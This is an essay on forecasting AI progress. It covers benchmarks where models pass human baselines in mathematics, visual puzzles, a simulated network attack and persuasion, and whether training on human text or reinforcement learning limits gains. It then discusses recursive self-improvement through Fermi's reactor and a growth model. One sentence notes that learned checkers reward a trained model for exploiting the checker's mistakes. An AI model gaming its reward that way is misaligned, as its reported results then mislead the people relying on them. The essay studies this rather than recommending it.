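In some ways, progress toward gold looked like the gradual improvement Christiano expects. A slightly worse system came a year earlier, and a competitor matched OpenAI within days. But the scores of 28 and 35 differ by a single problem, and a yearly contest can't show whether ability rose steadily or jumped in between. The method changed abruptly, from DeepMind's 2024 systems, which specialised in formal proofs and geometry, to the 2025 language models, which wrote ordinary proofs. Someone who thinks of progress as a series of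 new ideas could call that a jump, even though the score didn't rise much.

### From exams to research-level questions

The Olympiad uses school mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished problems that range from undergraduate to research level, with answers that a computer can check. To find a human baseline, Epoch AI invited about forty strong undergraduates and specialists to a competition at MIT in March 2025. Eight teams had four and a half hours for 23 questions and could use the internet but not AI, according to its report *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*

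The average team solved 19% of the questions, and the teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's model o4-mini solved 22%, all of which at least one team had also solved. After adjusting for the difficulty of the full benchmark, Epoch AI put the most informative human baseline at 30–50% and thought it likely that models would clearly exceed it by the end of 2025. They took slightly longer. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early 2026, raised the record on the main set to 50%. The human scores are low partly because the teams had about 12 minutes per question, while a typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

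In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. It has no human baseline, and no single person knows all the fields it covers. The table shows how quickly the scores rose.

| Date | Model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98%, on a corrected set |

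The July score comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, and the October score from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The last score is OpenAI's own, from *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the remaining problems private, so the 98% must be 40 of those 41, or 97.6%.

The last row isn't quite comparable with the others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a review in June removed seven of the 50 problems and corrected another twelve. If no model could get credit for those 19 problems before the review, the highest possible score was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was better than it looked. Some of the rise to 98% would then come from the corrections.

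Mistakes of this kind can also look like a limit on AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that repeated attempts by the same models would never solve more than 70%. Eight months later, the review found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the answer key may explain some of the apparent limit, though nobody has shown how far the faulty problems overlap with the unsolved ones.

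OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, which is a reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. But GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI couldn't see, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of the ones it had access to, though the difference could easily be chance.

### Problems nobody has solved

Humans score zero on open problems by definition, though mathematicians have tried much harder to solve some than others. A common source of these problems is the list of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list online, counts 1,217 problems, of which about 650 were still open in the summer of 2026.

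Claims about these problems need checking. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and that the problems had been open only in the sense that he didn't know the solutions. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results by Astra, with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that none had been through peer review. A Lean check shows that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

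Older models could do some of this too. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes a remark that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had both since proved one of the ten results. Knowing that a proof exists is a useful hint, and the models might not have found the proof without it. But their success suggests that some of the sudden progress came from people asking new questions.

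Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Bloom chose 68 open problems he considered important and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt, and had to write their proofs in Lean. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, but no successful one cost more than $1,400.

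The Lean requirement makes this a harsh test. OpenAI's proof about another Erdős problem, on unit distances, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them by proofs in a collection of over 700 that OpenAI released that month. The rise from 2 to 17 doesn't measure pace, because the 2 is one model's score on a fixed budget and the 17 counts solutions by anyone at any cost.

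Research ability is also still uneven. In the second round of First Proof, a contest that uses research problems, all four competing AI systems failed to solve the same three problems, Nature reported. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician on one of the teams, said some attempts had lacked one crucial, unexpected idea.

Mathematicians have nevertheless adopted these tools quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In 2021 Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems. This has come true for most exam problems, but only occasionally for important open ones.

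### Visual puzzles and the choice of baseline

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2025. The player sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. It has at least four human baselines:

- Among 407 members of the public, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report.
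- The foundation's website gives a human average of 60%, without making clear which puzzles it covers.
- *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates an average of 53% or lower on the 120 puzzles used to rank models.
- The leaderboard lists 100% for a "human panel", because at least two people solved each puzzle at least partly. No individual is known to have solved them all.

The testers earned $5 for each correct answer and had 90 minutes, so they had a strong incentive to skip hard puzzles rather than persist.

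In May 2025 the best model scored 3.0%, which Chollet and colleagues regard as too low to be meaningful. GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% in December, roughly level with the lowest of the four baselines. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, well above the two higher averages, and by July the best score was 92.5%. Models had passed the average tester within a year of scoring 3.0%, but they hadn't matched the panel.

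The next benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-3, also counts how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. That median excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is stricter than the average person's performance. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. If that is right, Astra beat the average tester even with the standard harness, where it scored 62.7%.

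### A simulated network attack

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three out of ten attempts in April 2026. In AISI's later tests, a newer version completed it in six out of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

These figures can't show when a model passed people. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* reports AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours, which is a duration, not a success rate. Ten attempts are also very few. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, they would still differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time.

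### Persuasion

Persuasion has unusually thorough human baselines. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British political issues by text message with either a person or an AI. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed these ratings, compared with a neutral chat. The AI figures are the human scores plus the AI's measured lead.

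| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13–14 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

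The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. So an AI can pass people on the overall result before its arguments are better than theirs at the same length. Its speed lets it pass them sooner, but that doesn't mean its ability rises faster afterwards.

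These experiments can't measure the pace of progress, because they took place over a short period and the researchers combined the results of several models. Earlier studies found AI about as persuasive as ordinary people, but they covered other issues and used other methods. Measuring the pace would require running older and newer models through the same experiment.

### How long the recent crossings took

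The table compares the tests for which at least some dates are available. "Below" is counted from the benchmark's publication or, for the Olympiad, from OpenAI's first results on Olympiad problems in February 2022. Dates of model releases and announcements stand in for the dates when models gained the ability, so most figures could be off by a month or two.

| Test | Human range used | Months below | Months within | Months above by November 2026 |
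|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad | Silver medal to gold medal | 29 | 12 | Unknown |
| FrontierMath, main set | Average team to 50% | 5 | 11 | About 8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester (53%) to the full panel | 9 | At least 7 | None by July |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | Average tester (48%) to the median successful player | 3–6 | Less than 3 | About 2 |

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average tester in June, at 38.3% under settings similar to the adapted harness. The comparison with Astra isn't exact, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score is from the public puzzles and Astra's is from hidden ones. For FrontierMath, the lower mark comes from the 23 competition questions and the upper one from Epoch AI's adjusted estimate for the full set.

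Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, and Go programs took more than 30. Much of the difference between these times and those in the table comes from the width of the ranges. None of the ranges in the table goes from a beginner to the best living person. A beginner at chess and a world champion are 2,000 rating points apart, while DeepMind's silver-level score was one problem below the following year's gold threshold.

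The time spent below human level is even less comparable, because people wrote these benchmarks when AI was close to solving them. Computers first proved theorems in 1956 and took another 69 years to reach Olympiad gold in mathematics, longer than they took to pass the world champion in chess.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* covers a wider range of mathematics. According to its summary, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025, about 18 months later, AI was solving extremely hard problems designed for top experts. This is a broad judgement rather than a measurement, and it leaves out original research. Even so, 18 months is far shorter than any of the board-game crossings, and the difference in range explains much less of that gap. Higher spending is one likely reason for the faster progress.

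### Why the pace afterwards is so hard to read

On ARC-AGI-2, we can try to compare the pace of progress, in log-odds, before and after models passed the average tester, but this requires knowing the highest possible score. Some of the puzzles are deliberately ambiguous, so even a perfect solver might miss a few. The table shows the gain in log-odds per month under three assumptions about the highest possible score.

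| Period | Scores | Maximum 100% | Maximum 95% | Maximum 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 2025 | 3.0% to 52.9% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 52.9% to 84.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| February–July 2026 | 84.6% to 92.5% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

Progress in the last period was less than a third as fast as in the first if a perfect solver would score 100%, but slightly faster than in the first if a perfect solver would score 93%. This assumption barely matters while models are below the average tester, but once they are above, it determines whether progress appears to have slowed. On FrontierMath Tier 4, only one private problem remains unsolved, so later models can hardly show any progress.

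Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests several ways around this. Researchers can set problems that no human has solved, or tasks such as making a program run faster, where scores can keep rising past any existing human result. They can also have people judge AI's work alongside human work, as the Olympiad's judges did in 2025.

On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the score can't go above 100%, but the number of actions behind it can keep falling. With the adapted harness, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, and a later model could use fewer still, though every level takes some minimum number of moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% in May. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected models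 to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

Open problems are much less likely to run out, but they aren't evenly spaced in difficulty. Models tend to solve the easier ones first, so the number solved each year could fall even as the models improved. It could also rise because a company spent more on attempts. Ratings based on direct competition, such as Elo ratings in chess, also avoid the ceiling. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that such ratings only measure the chance of beating an opponent. If a model's chance of outscoring someone on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, it gains the same amount in log-odds each time, but its mathematical ability may not have increased by equal amounts.

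## Could progress slow at human level because models learn from people?

Flattening scores can make progress look slower once models pass people, but progress might also actually slow because of how developers train language models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of human writing. While the model is worse than the people who wrote the text, the text is full of examples of things it can't do yet. Once it writes as well as they do, the text has no better examples for it to copy. On this view, the pace below human level partly reflects how quickly models learn what people already know, so it is a poor guide to the pace afterwards.

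People who make this argument may mean any of these claims:

- A model can't get better than the average author of its training text.
- It can't get better than the best author.
- It can get better than all of them, but only more slowly.

It is implausible that learning from people limits models to the ability of the average author, because a model's predictions depend on who seems to be writing. Given the opening of a physics paper, it predicts what a physicist would write. A limit at the ability of the best author is harder to rule out, and it is even harder to rule out that progress slows without stopping.

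### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the training task can demand more than human ability, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. A person can write "8,051, 83, 97" by picking 83 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that has seen only "8,051" has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, researchers writing a paper only have to report what happened in their experiment, while the model has to predict it.

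Eliezer Yudkowsky called it a "naked mathematical truth" that predicting human text is harder than being a human. Some commenters on his post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, thought this didn't follow, since being a human has no maximum score either, and a cleverer person does better at it. His critics mostly accepted, though, that a model can still lower its prediction error after it reaches human ability. The training task therefore doesn't limit models to human level, but this doesn't show that any real model will exceed that level.

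Language models long ago passed people at predicting the next word, the task they are trained on. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even the smallest version of GPT-3 did this more accurately than people, though it was far below human level at almost everything else.

The claim about slower gains is also compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because lines like the one with the primes are rare. Suppose one word in a million takes more than human skill to predict, and each such word adds ten times as much to the model's error as an average word. Learning to predict them all perfectly would lower the model's total error by only 0.001%. By OpenAI's scaling law, a tenfold increase in computing power lowers total error by about 11%, so training would put very little pressure on the model to acquire those skills.

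A model may also have an ability and not use it. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows you so well that she can predict your mistakes, and who makes them on purpose when she plays you.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the best-author ceiling with chess. They started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained three models, each only on games by players below a different rating limit. The models had 50 million parameters and saw only the moves and results as text, without the rules, the players' ratings or the board. Each model played 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

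| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating | Gain over the best teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,450–1,500 | 450–500 |
| 1,300 | About 1,500 | About 200 |
| 1,500 | No higher than its teachers' | None |

A lead of 450 points means an expected score of about 93%, so the first model was much stronger than any player it had learned from.

It achieved this only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choice. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose it gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. At temperature 1, it plays them in those proportions. At 0.1, it plays the first about 90% of the time, and that share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

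At temperature 1, a perfect imitator plays like a random mixture of its teachers. Its average result then provably equals the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best teacher's. At a temperature near zero, the model in effect takes a vote among the teachers. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes most of their blunders. Much of the improvement came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot.

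Voting doesn't help when most of the teachers make the same mistake. If 60% of them choose the same bad move, the model will always play it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model with the 1,500 limit failed because its teachers played too much alike. It may also have failed because a model this small can't play much better than 1,500 from text alone. The two successful models both ended up near that rating.

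The experiment shows that a model can outperform the best person it learned from, at least when those people are weak amateurs. But the gain was smaller when the people were more skilled, as expected if the claim about slower gains is true. The researchers say that removing human errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find.

They also prove that a model can beat every teacher by combining specialists, each good at different positions. This probably matters more for language models, because no one person is an expert in law, medicine and programming. But a model could learn everything in the textbooks and still have trouble discovering anything new.

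### Training without examples

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without any human games, by learning from the results of games against itself. Developers now do something similar with language models, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs tasks with results that a computer can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct answers, passed software tests, valid proofs and simulator scores among the possible signals. In a common version, training works like this:

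1. The model writes several solutions to one problem, say eight.
2. A program gives 1 to each correct solution and 0 to each wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the group's average. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The training software adjusts the model to make solutions with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely.
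5. It repeats this with many other problems.

According to *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), developers usually begin with a small set of worked solutions, often written by human experts, but reinforcement learning needs only questions and final answers, not worked solutions.

Step 3 fails when all eight solutions are wrong, because every score then equals the average and the model learns nothing. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of the eight succeeds 57% of the time. With a 1% chance per attempt, that falls to 8%, and with a 0.1% chance, to 0.8%. A mathematics problem can be so hard that every attempt fails, but AlphaGo Zero never had this difficulty because it played against itself and one side always won.

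### Does it add ability or only draw it out?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. Each model got up to several hundred attempts at each problem, sometimes over a thousand, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

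| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The real models behaved in much the same way. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the questions within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely got right, they found valid reasoning for 24. They concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at using abilities it already has, but doesn't give it new ones. Training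 on a stronger model's solutions did add ability, but that again requires something better to copy.

If this is generally true, reinforcement learning gives a one-off boost. Progress would be fast while developers drew out the abilities that models had gained in pretraining, and would then slow to the pace at which pretraining improves.

Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on where the model starts. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to the first digit. All three learned each operation almost perfectly. Qu then used reinforcement learning to train them on problems that combined the operations. The table shows their success rates before and after this training, by how many worked examples of combined problems they had seen beforehand.

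| Worked combinations seen | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 5% → 31% | 55% → 98% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 19% → 87% | 96% → 99% |

Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before training began, which may explain why it looks like an exception in the first row. The other two models apparently had no successes to build on. With 100 worked combinations, training also increased the share of problems Qwen3 could solve within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%. So training can increase the range of problems a model can solve as well as its reliability, as long as the model succeeds occasionally to begin with.

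*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on earlier training. Applying reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models also increased the number of problems they solved within 32 attempts. When the models had first learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning mostly just made them more reliable.

Giving a model credit for partial success can solve the problem of having no successes to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train models to produce a particular film quotation. With all-or-nothing scoring, a model that started with a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so, while one that started at 0.5% never did. The paper reports that models can learn even behaviour they almost never show if the score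 rises as they get closer to it. But the researchers had to know the quotation to score how close a model came. For a mathematics problem, they gave credit for five steps of the known solution, and nobody can list such steps for a problem that no person has solved.

Developers can still set problems in order of difficulty, so that success on some brings the next within reach. How far this can go is unclear. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, improving significantly on the original model may require exponentially many checked answers. But worst cases are weak evidence about typical problems, and the experiments above used much smaller models than the leading ones. AI has now proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so the ability of the best human author can't be a strict limit in mathematics. The original models might have found some of those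 proofs once in a million attempts, but only the companies could test this.

### Fields without quick checks

Because the training needs a checker, it depends on whether a computer can recognise good work rather than on whether people have already done that work. In some experiments, Yue and colleagues used 1,024 solutions for each adjustment of the model, eight for each of 128 problems. A computer can check that many answers in seconds, but a specialist who needed ten minutes for each would take 171 hours. The same specialist would need almost 13 working years for the 150 adjustments in each of Qu's runs. If the check is a clinical trial or the success of a business strategy, each result may take years.

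Developers can train another model to imitate human judges and use it as the checker. This brings back some dependence on people, though people can often recognise better work than they could produce. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes another weakness, which is that this setup rewards the model being trained for exploiting the checker's mistakes. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) reports that current methods work well in mathematics and programming but are hard to extend to open-ended fields.

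In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves only skills that have checkable results and that companies care enough about to train. He concludes that benchmark scores are a worse guide to other skills than they were before reasoning models.

Some evidence suggests that the other skills lag, but it is thin. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Real work also differs from benchmarks in other ways, so the lack of quick checks may not be the main cause.

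Persuasion is relevant here because nobody can check an argument by running a program. When limited to human speed and message length, AI only tied with the coached debaters, roughly as expected if models had learned to argue as well as the best people and no better. But this is a single experiment, and the next models may beat the debaters.

### Slower growth in computing power

If AI progress slows in the next few years, the cause may be unrelated to models reaching human level. In February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, because the cheap ways to use more computing power are running out. He thought companies could increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched that used for pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that.

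Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 10. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 110 to 200, which is less than double. The next tenfold increase raises it to 1,100, and a third raises it to 10,100. The third increase multiplies the total by about nine, almost as much as if pretraining had also grown tenfold.

Ord also thinks the returns are poor. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. This agrees with OpenAI's scaling law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by 11%, so six such increases leave about half of it. He also compared two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. When the model had 100 times as long to think, its score on a mathematics test rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement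 learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from longer thinking would take 10,000 times as much training.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on a few points from graphs without numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better training methods can more than double the gain from the same increase. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens (words or pieces of words) in April 2025 but only 5 million that December. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* adds that even if spending levelled off, better algorithms would multiply effective computing power by about 3 a year and better chips by 1.4. Together they would multiply it by 4.2 a year, or tenfold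 every 1.6 years.

These replies weaken Ord's estimate more than his general point, because a tenfold increase every 1.6 years could still be slower than the current pace, which also reflects growing spending. Epoch AI itself expects slower growth for another reason. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and use, because companies need new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. That would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Spending growth has not slowed in this way so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on computing was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic.

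The two causes should leave different traces.

| Cause | When progress slows | Where it slows |
|---|---|---|
| No better human examples | When models match the best people in each field | Mainly in fields without quick checks |
| Slower growth in computing power | At about the same time everywhere | In all fields, even where people are still far better |

*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that human text will run out at about the same time as growth in computing power slows, around 2029. Text can run out while a model is still worse than the people who wrote it, so this is a different problem from running out of better examples. If progress slows at the end of the decade, forecasters should therefore look first at fields where models are still well below human level, because a slowdown there couldn't come from having passed the best human examples.

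## Does the pace change once AI does AI research?

Anyone who extends an AI trend assumes that the inputs behind it will keep growing at the same pace. So far, companies have improved AI by hiring researchers, buying chips and making software more efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI can do the researchers' work, the supply of researchers will no longer depend only on hiring, which could break the old trend. Unlike a star researcher, a model can be copied and run on as many chips as a company can spare, and a software improvement makes every copy better.

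Some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to its own development, some mean feedback strong enough to make growth keep accelerating, and others mean AI that develops its successors without people (METR, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the term. They ask whether AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing, and they call this self-sustaining acceleration.

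Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Each improvement might make the next one so much harder to find that progress would slow even with AI doing the research.

### The gap between 0.999 and 1.001

Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that AI had progressed far without improving itself, but still expected self-improvement to take over abruptly at some point. Christiano had argued in *Takeoff speeds* that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to nuclear reactors.

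When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Suppose a constant source also adds one neutron per generation. Each added neutron leaves k neutrons after one generation, k² after two and so on, so if k is below 1 the total settles at

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

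If each neutron in a nuclear chain reaction produces k more on average, one starting neutron leads to a total of 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it's 0.99 and 1,000 when it's 0.999. If k is above 1, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky pointed out that between 0.999 and 1.001 "there is a very huge gap in output behavior", although two such reactors would be almost identical. He thought a mediocre self-improving AI might come only a month or an hour before a great one.

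The gap takes a while to open, however.

| Generations | Neutrons if k = 0.999 | Neutrons if k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million |

Ten thousand generations of neutrons go by in minutes, while a generation of AI systems takes months. A self-improvement loop with a k of 1.001 would be too slow to matter to anyone alive today. Doubling takes ln 2 / ln k generations, which is about 70 if k is 1.01, seven if it's 1.1 and one if it's 2. So how much warning people get depends on how fast k rises, not just on whether there is a threshold. If k goes from 0.9 to 2 between one model and the next, Yudkowsky is right that there will be hardly any warning. If it rises gradually over a decade, people will have years of experience with AI that improves itself slowly.

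Christiano suggested measuring this directly by asking how long a given AI would take to reach superintelligence if it worked alone. He guessed that this time halves every year. At that rate, an AI that needs two years would come about 13 years before one that needs two hours, so the first would have finished long before people could build the second. Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that the two-year AI would come first, but doubted that it would come more than two years earlier. Cotra suggested that they both expected the time to fall from infinity to some finite number, which Yudkowsky expected to be small and Christiano expected to be large.

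In a reactor, the number starts out large because doublings take very long just above the threshold. This supports Christiano's view, but only while k stays near 1. A reactor's operators decide how far to raise k, but AI that gets better at research may raise its own k.

### How Fermi's team found the threshold from below

Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in late 1942 by stacking graphite bricks and lumps of uranium in layers. As the pile grew, a smaller share of the neutrons escaped and k rose. The team needed to know beforehand which layer would bring k to 1 so that they wouldn't reach it by accident.

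Every night the pile's builders left a piece of indium foil near its centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the foil had become. This radioactivity would become infinite at the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction, but Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* explains that an approach to infinity is hard to observe, so they divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the radioactivity. If the uranium and graphite could only just sustain a reaction in a pile of infinite size, this ratio would stay constant as the pile grew. With better materials, it would fall as the pile grew and reach zero at the threshold.

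The readings in the table are from *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952). The last column shows where a straight line through the ratios in that row and the row above would put the threshold.

| Layer | Activity (counts per minute) | Radius² / activity | Threshold by straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | Layer 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | Layer 50 |
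| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | Layer 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | Layer 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | Layer 56 |
| 57 | Grows without limit | | |

Someone who extrapolated the activity would have had no warning of the threshold. Activity rose by about 12% per layer between layers 15 and 36, and at that rate it would have reached about 5,300 at layer 57. The ratio gave a usable forecast by layer 36. The straight line put the threshold about six layers too early, which erred on the safe side, and later readings corrected it. Fermi put the threshold at about layer 56, and the team stopped at 57. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, two of the physicists took measurements after the last layer was added on 1 December and were certain that the pile would work. It ran the next day. Engineers still plot the inverse of a reactor's neutron multiplication for this purpose, according to a post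 on Physics Stack Exchange.

Predictions from tests on smaller structures were less accurate. The team had tested each combination of uranium and graphite separately, and Fermi estimated that these tests put the multiplication factor 0.003 or 0.004 too low. That was enough to make the full pile seem to need more layers than it did. Smyth reports that the pile reached the threshold at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. If the team had relied on those estimates and taken no measurements during construction, they could have passed the threshold without knowing it. Tests of separate research skills could mislead AI forecasters in the same way, because they don't measure the complete loop.

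The finished pile had a k of about 1.0006, and its activity doubled roughly every minute. It was that slow because the reaction couldn't grow without the small share of neutrons, well under 1%, that emerge seconds after an atom splits. If k had been above about 1.007, the immediate neutrons would have been enough on their own, and the activity would have doubled in a fraction of a second. AI development also has slow and fast feedback. An improvement that requires a new training run takes months to help with further research, while a better tool for existing models can help within days. If the fast improvements were ever enough to sustain the loop on their own, training time would no longer limit its speed.

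The readings from 1942 show that people can locate a threshold before they reach it if they track the right quantity. Fermi knew what to track because he already had a good theory of neutrons. Economists have proposed a theory for AI research, but it's much less certain.

### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Let R be the amount of research effort. The usual model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, is

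growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when research effort rises. It is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

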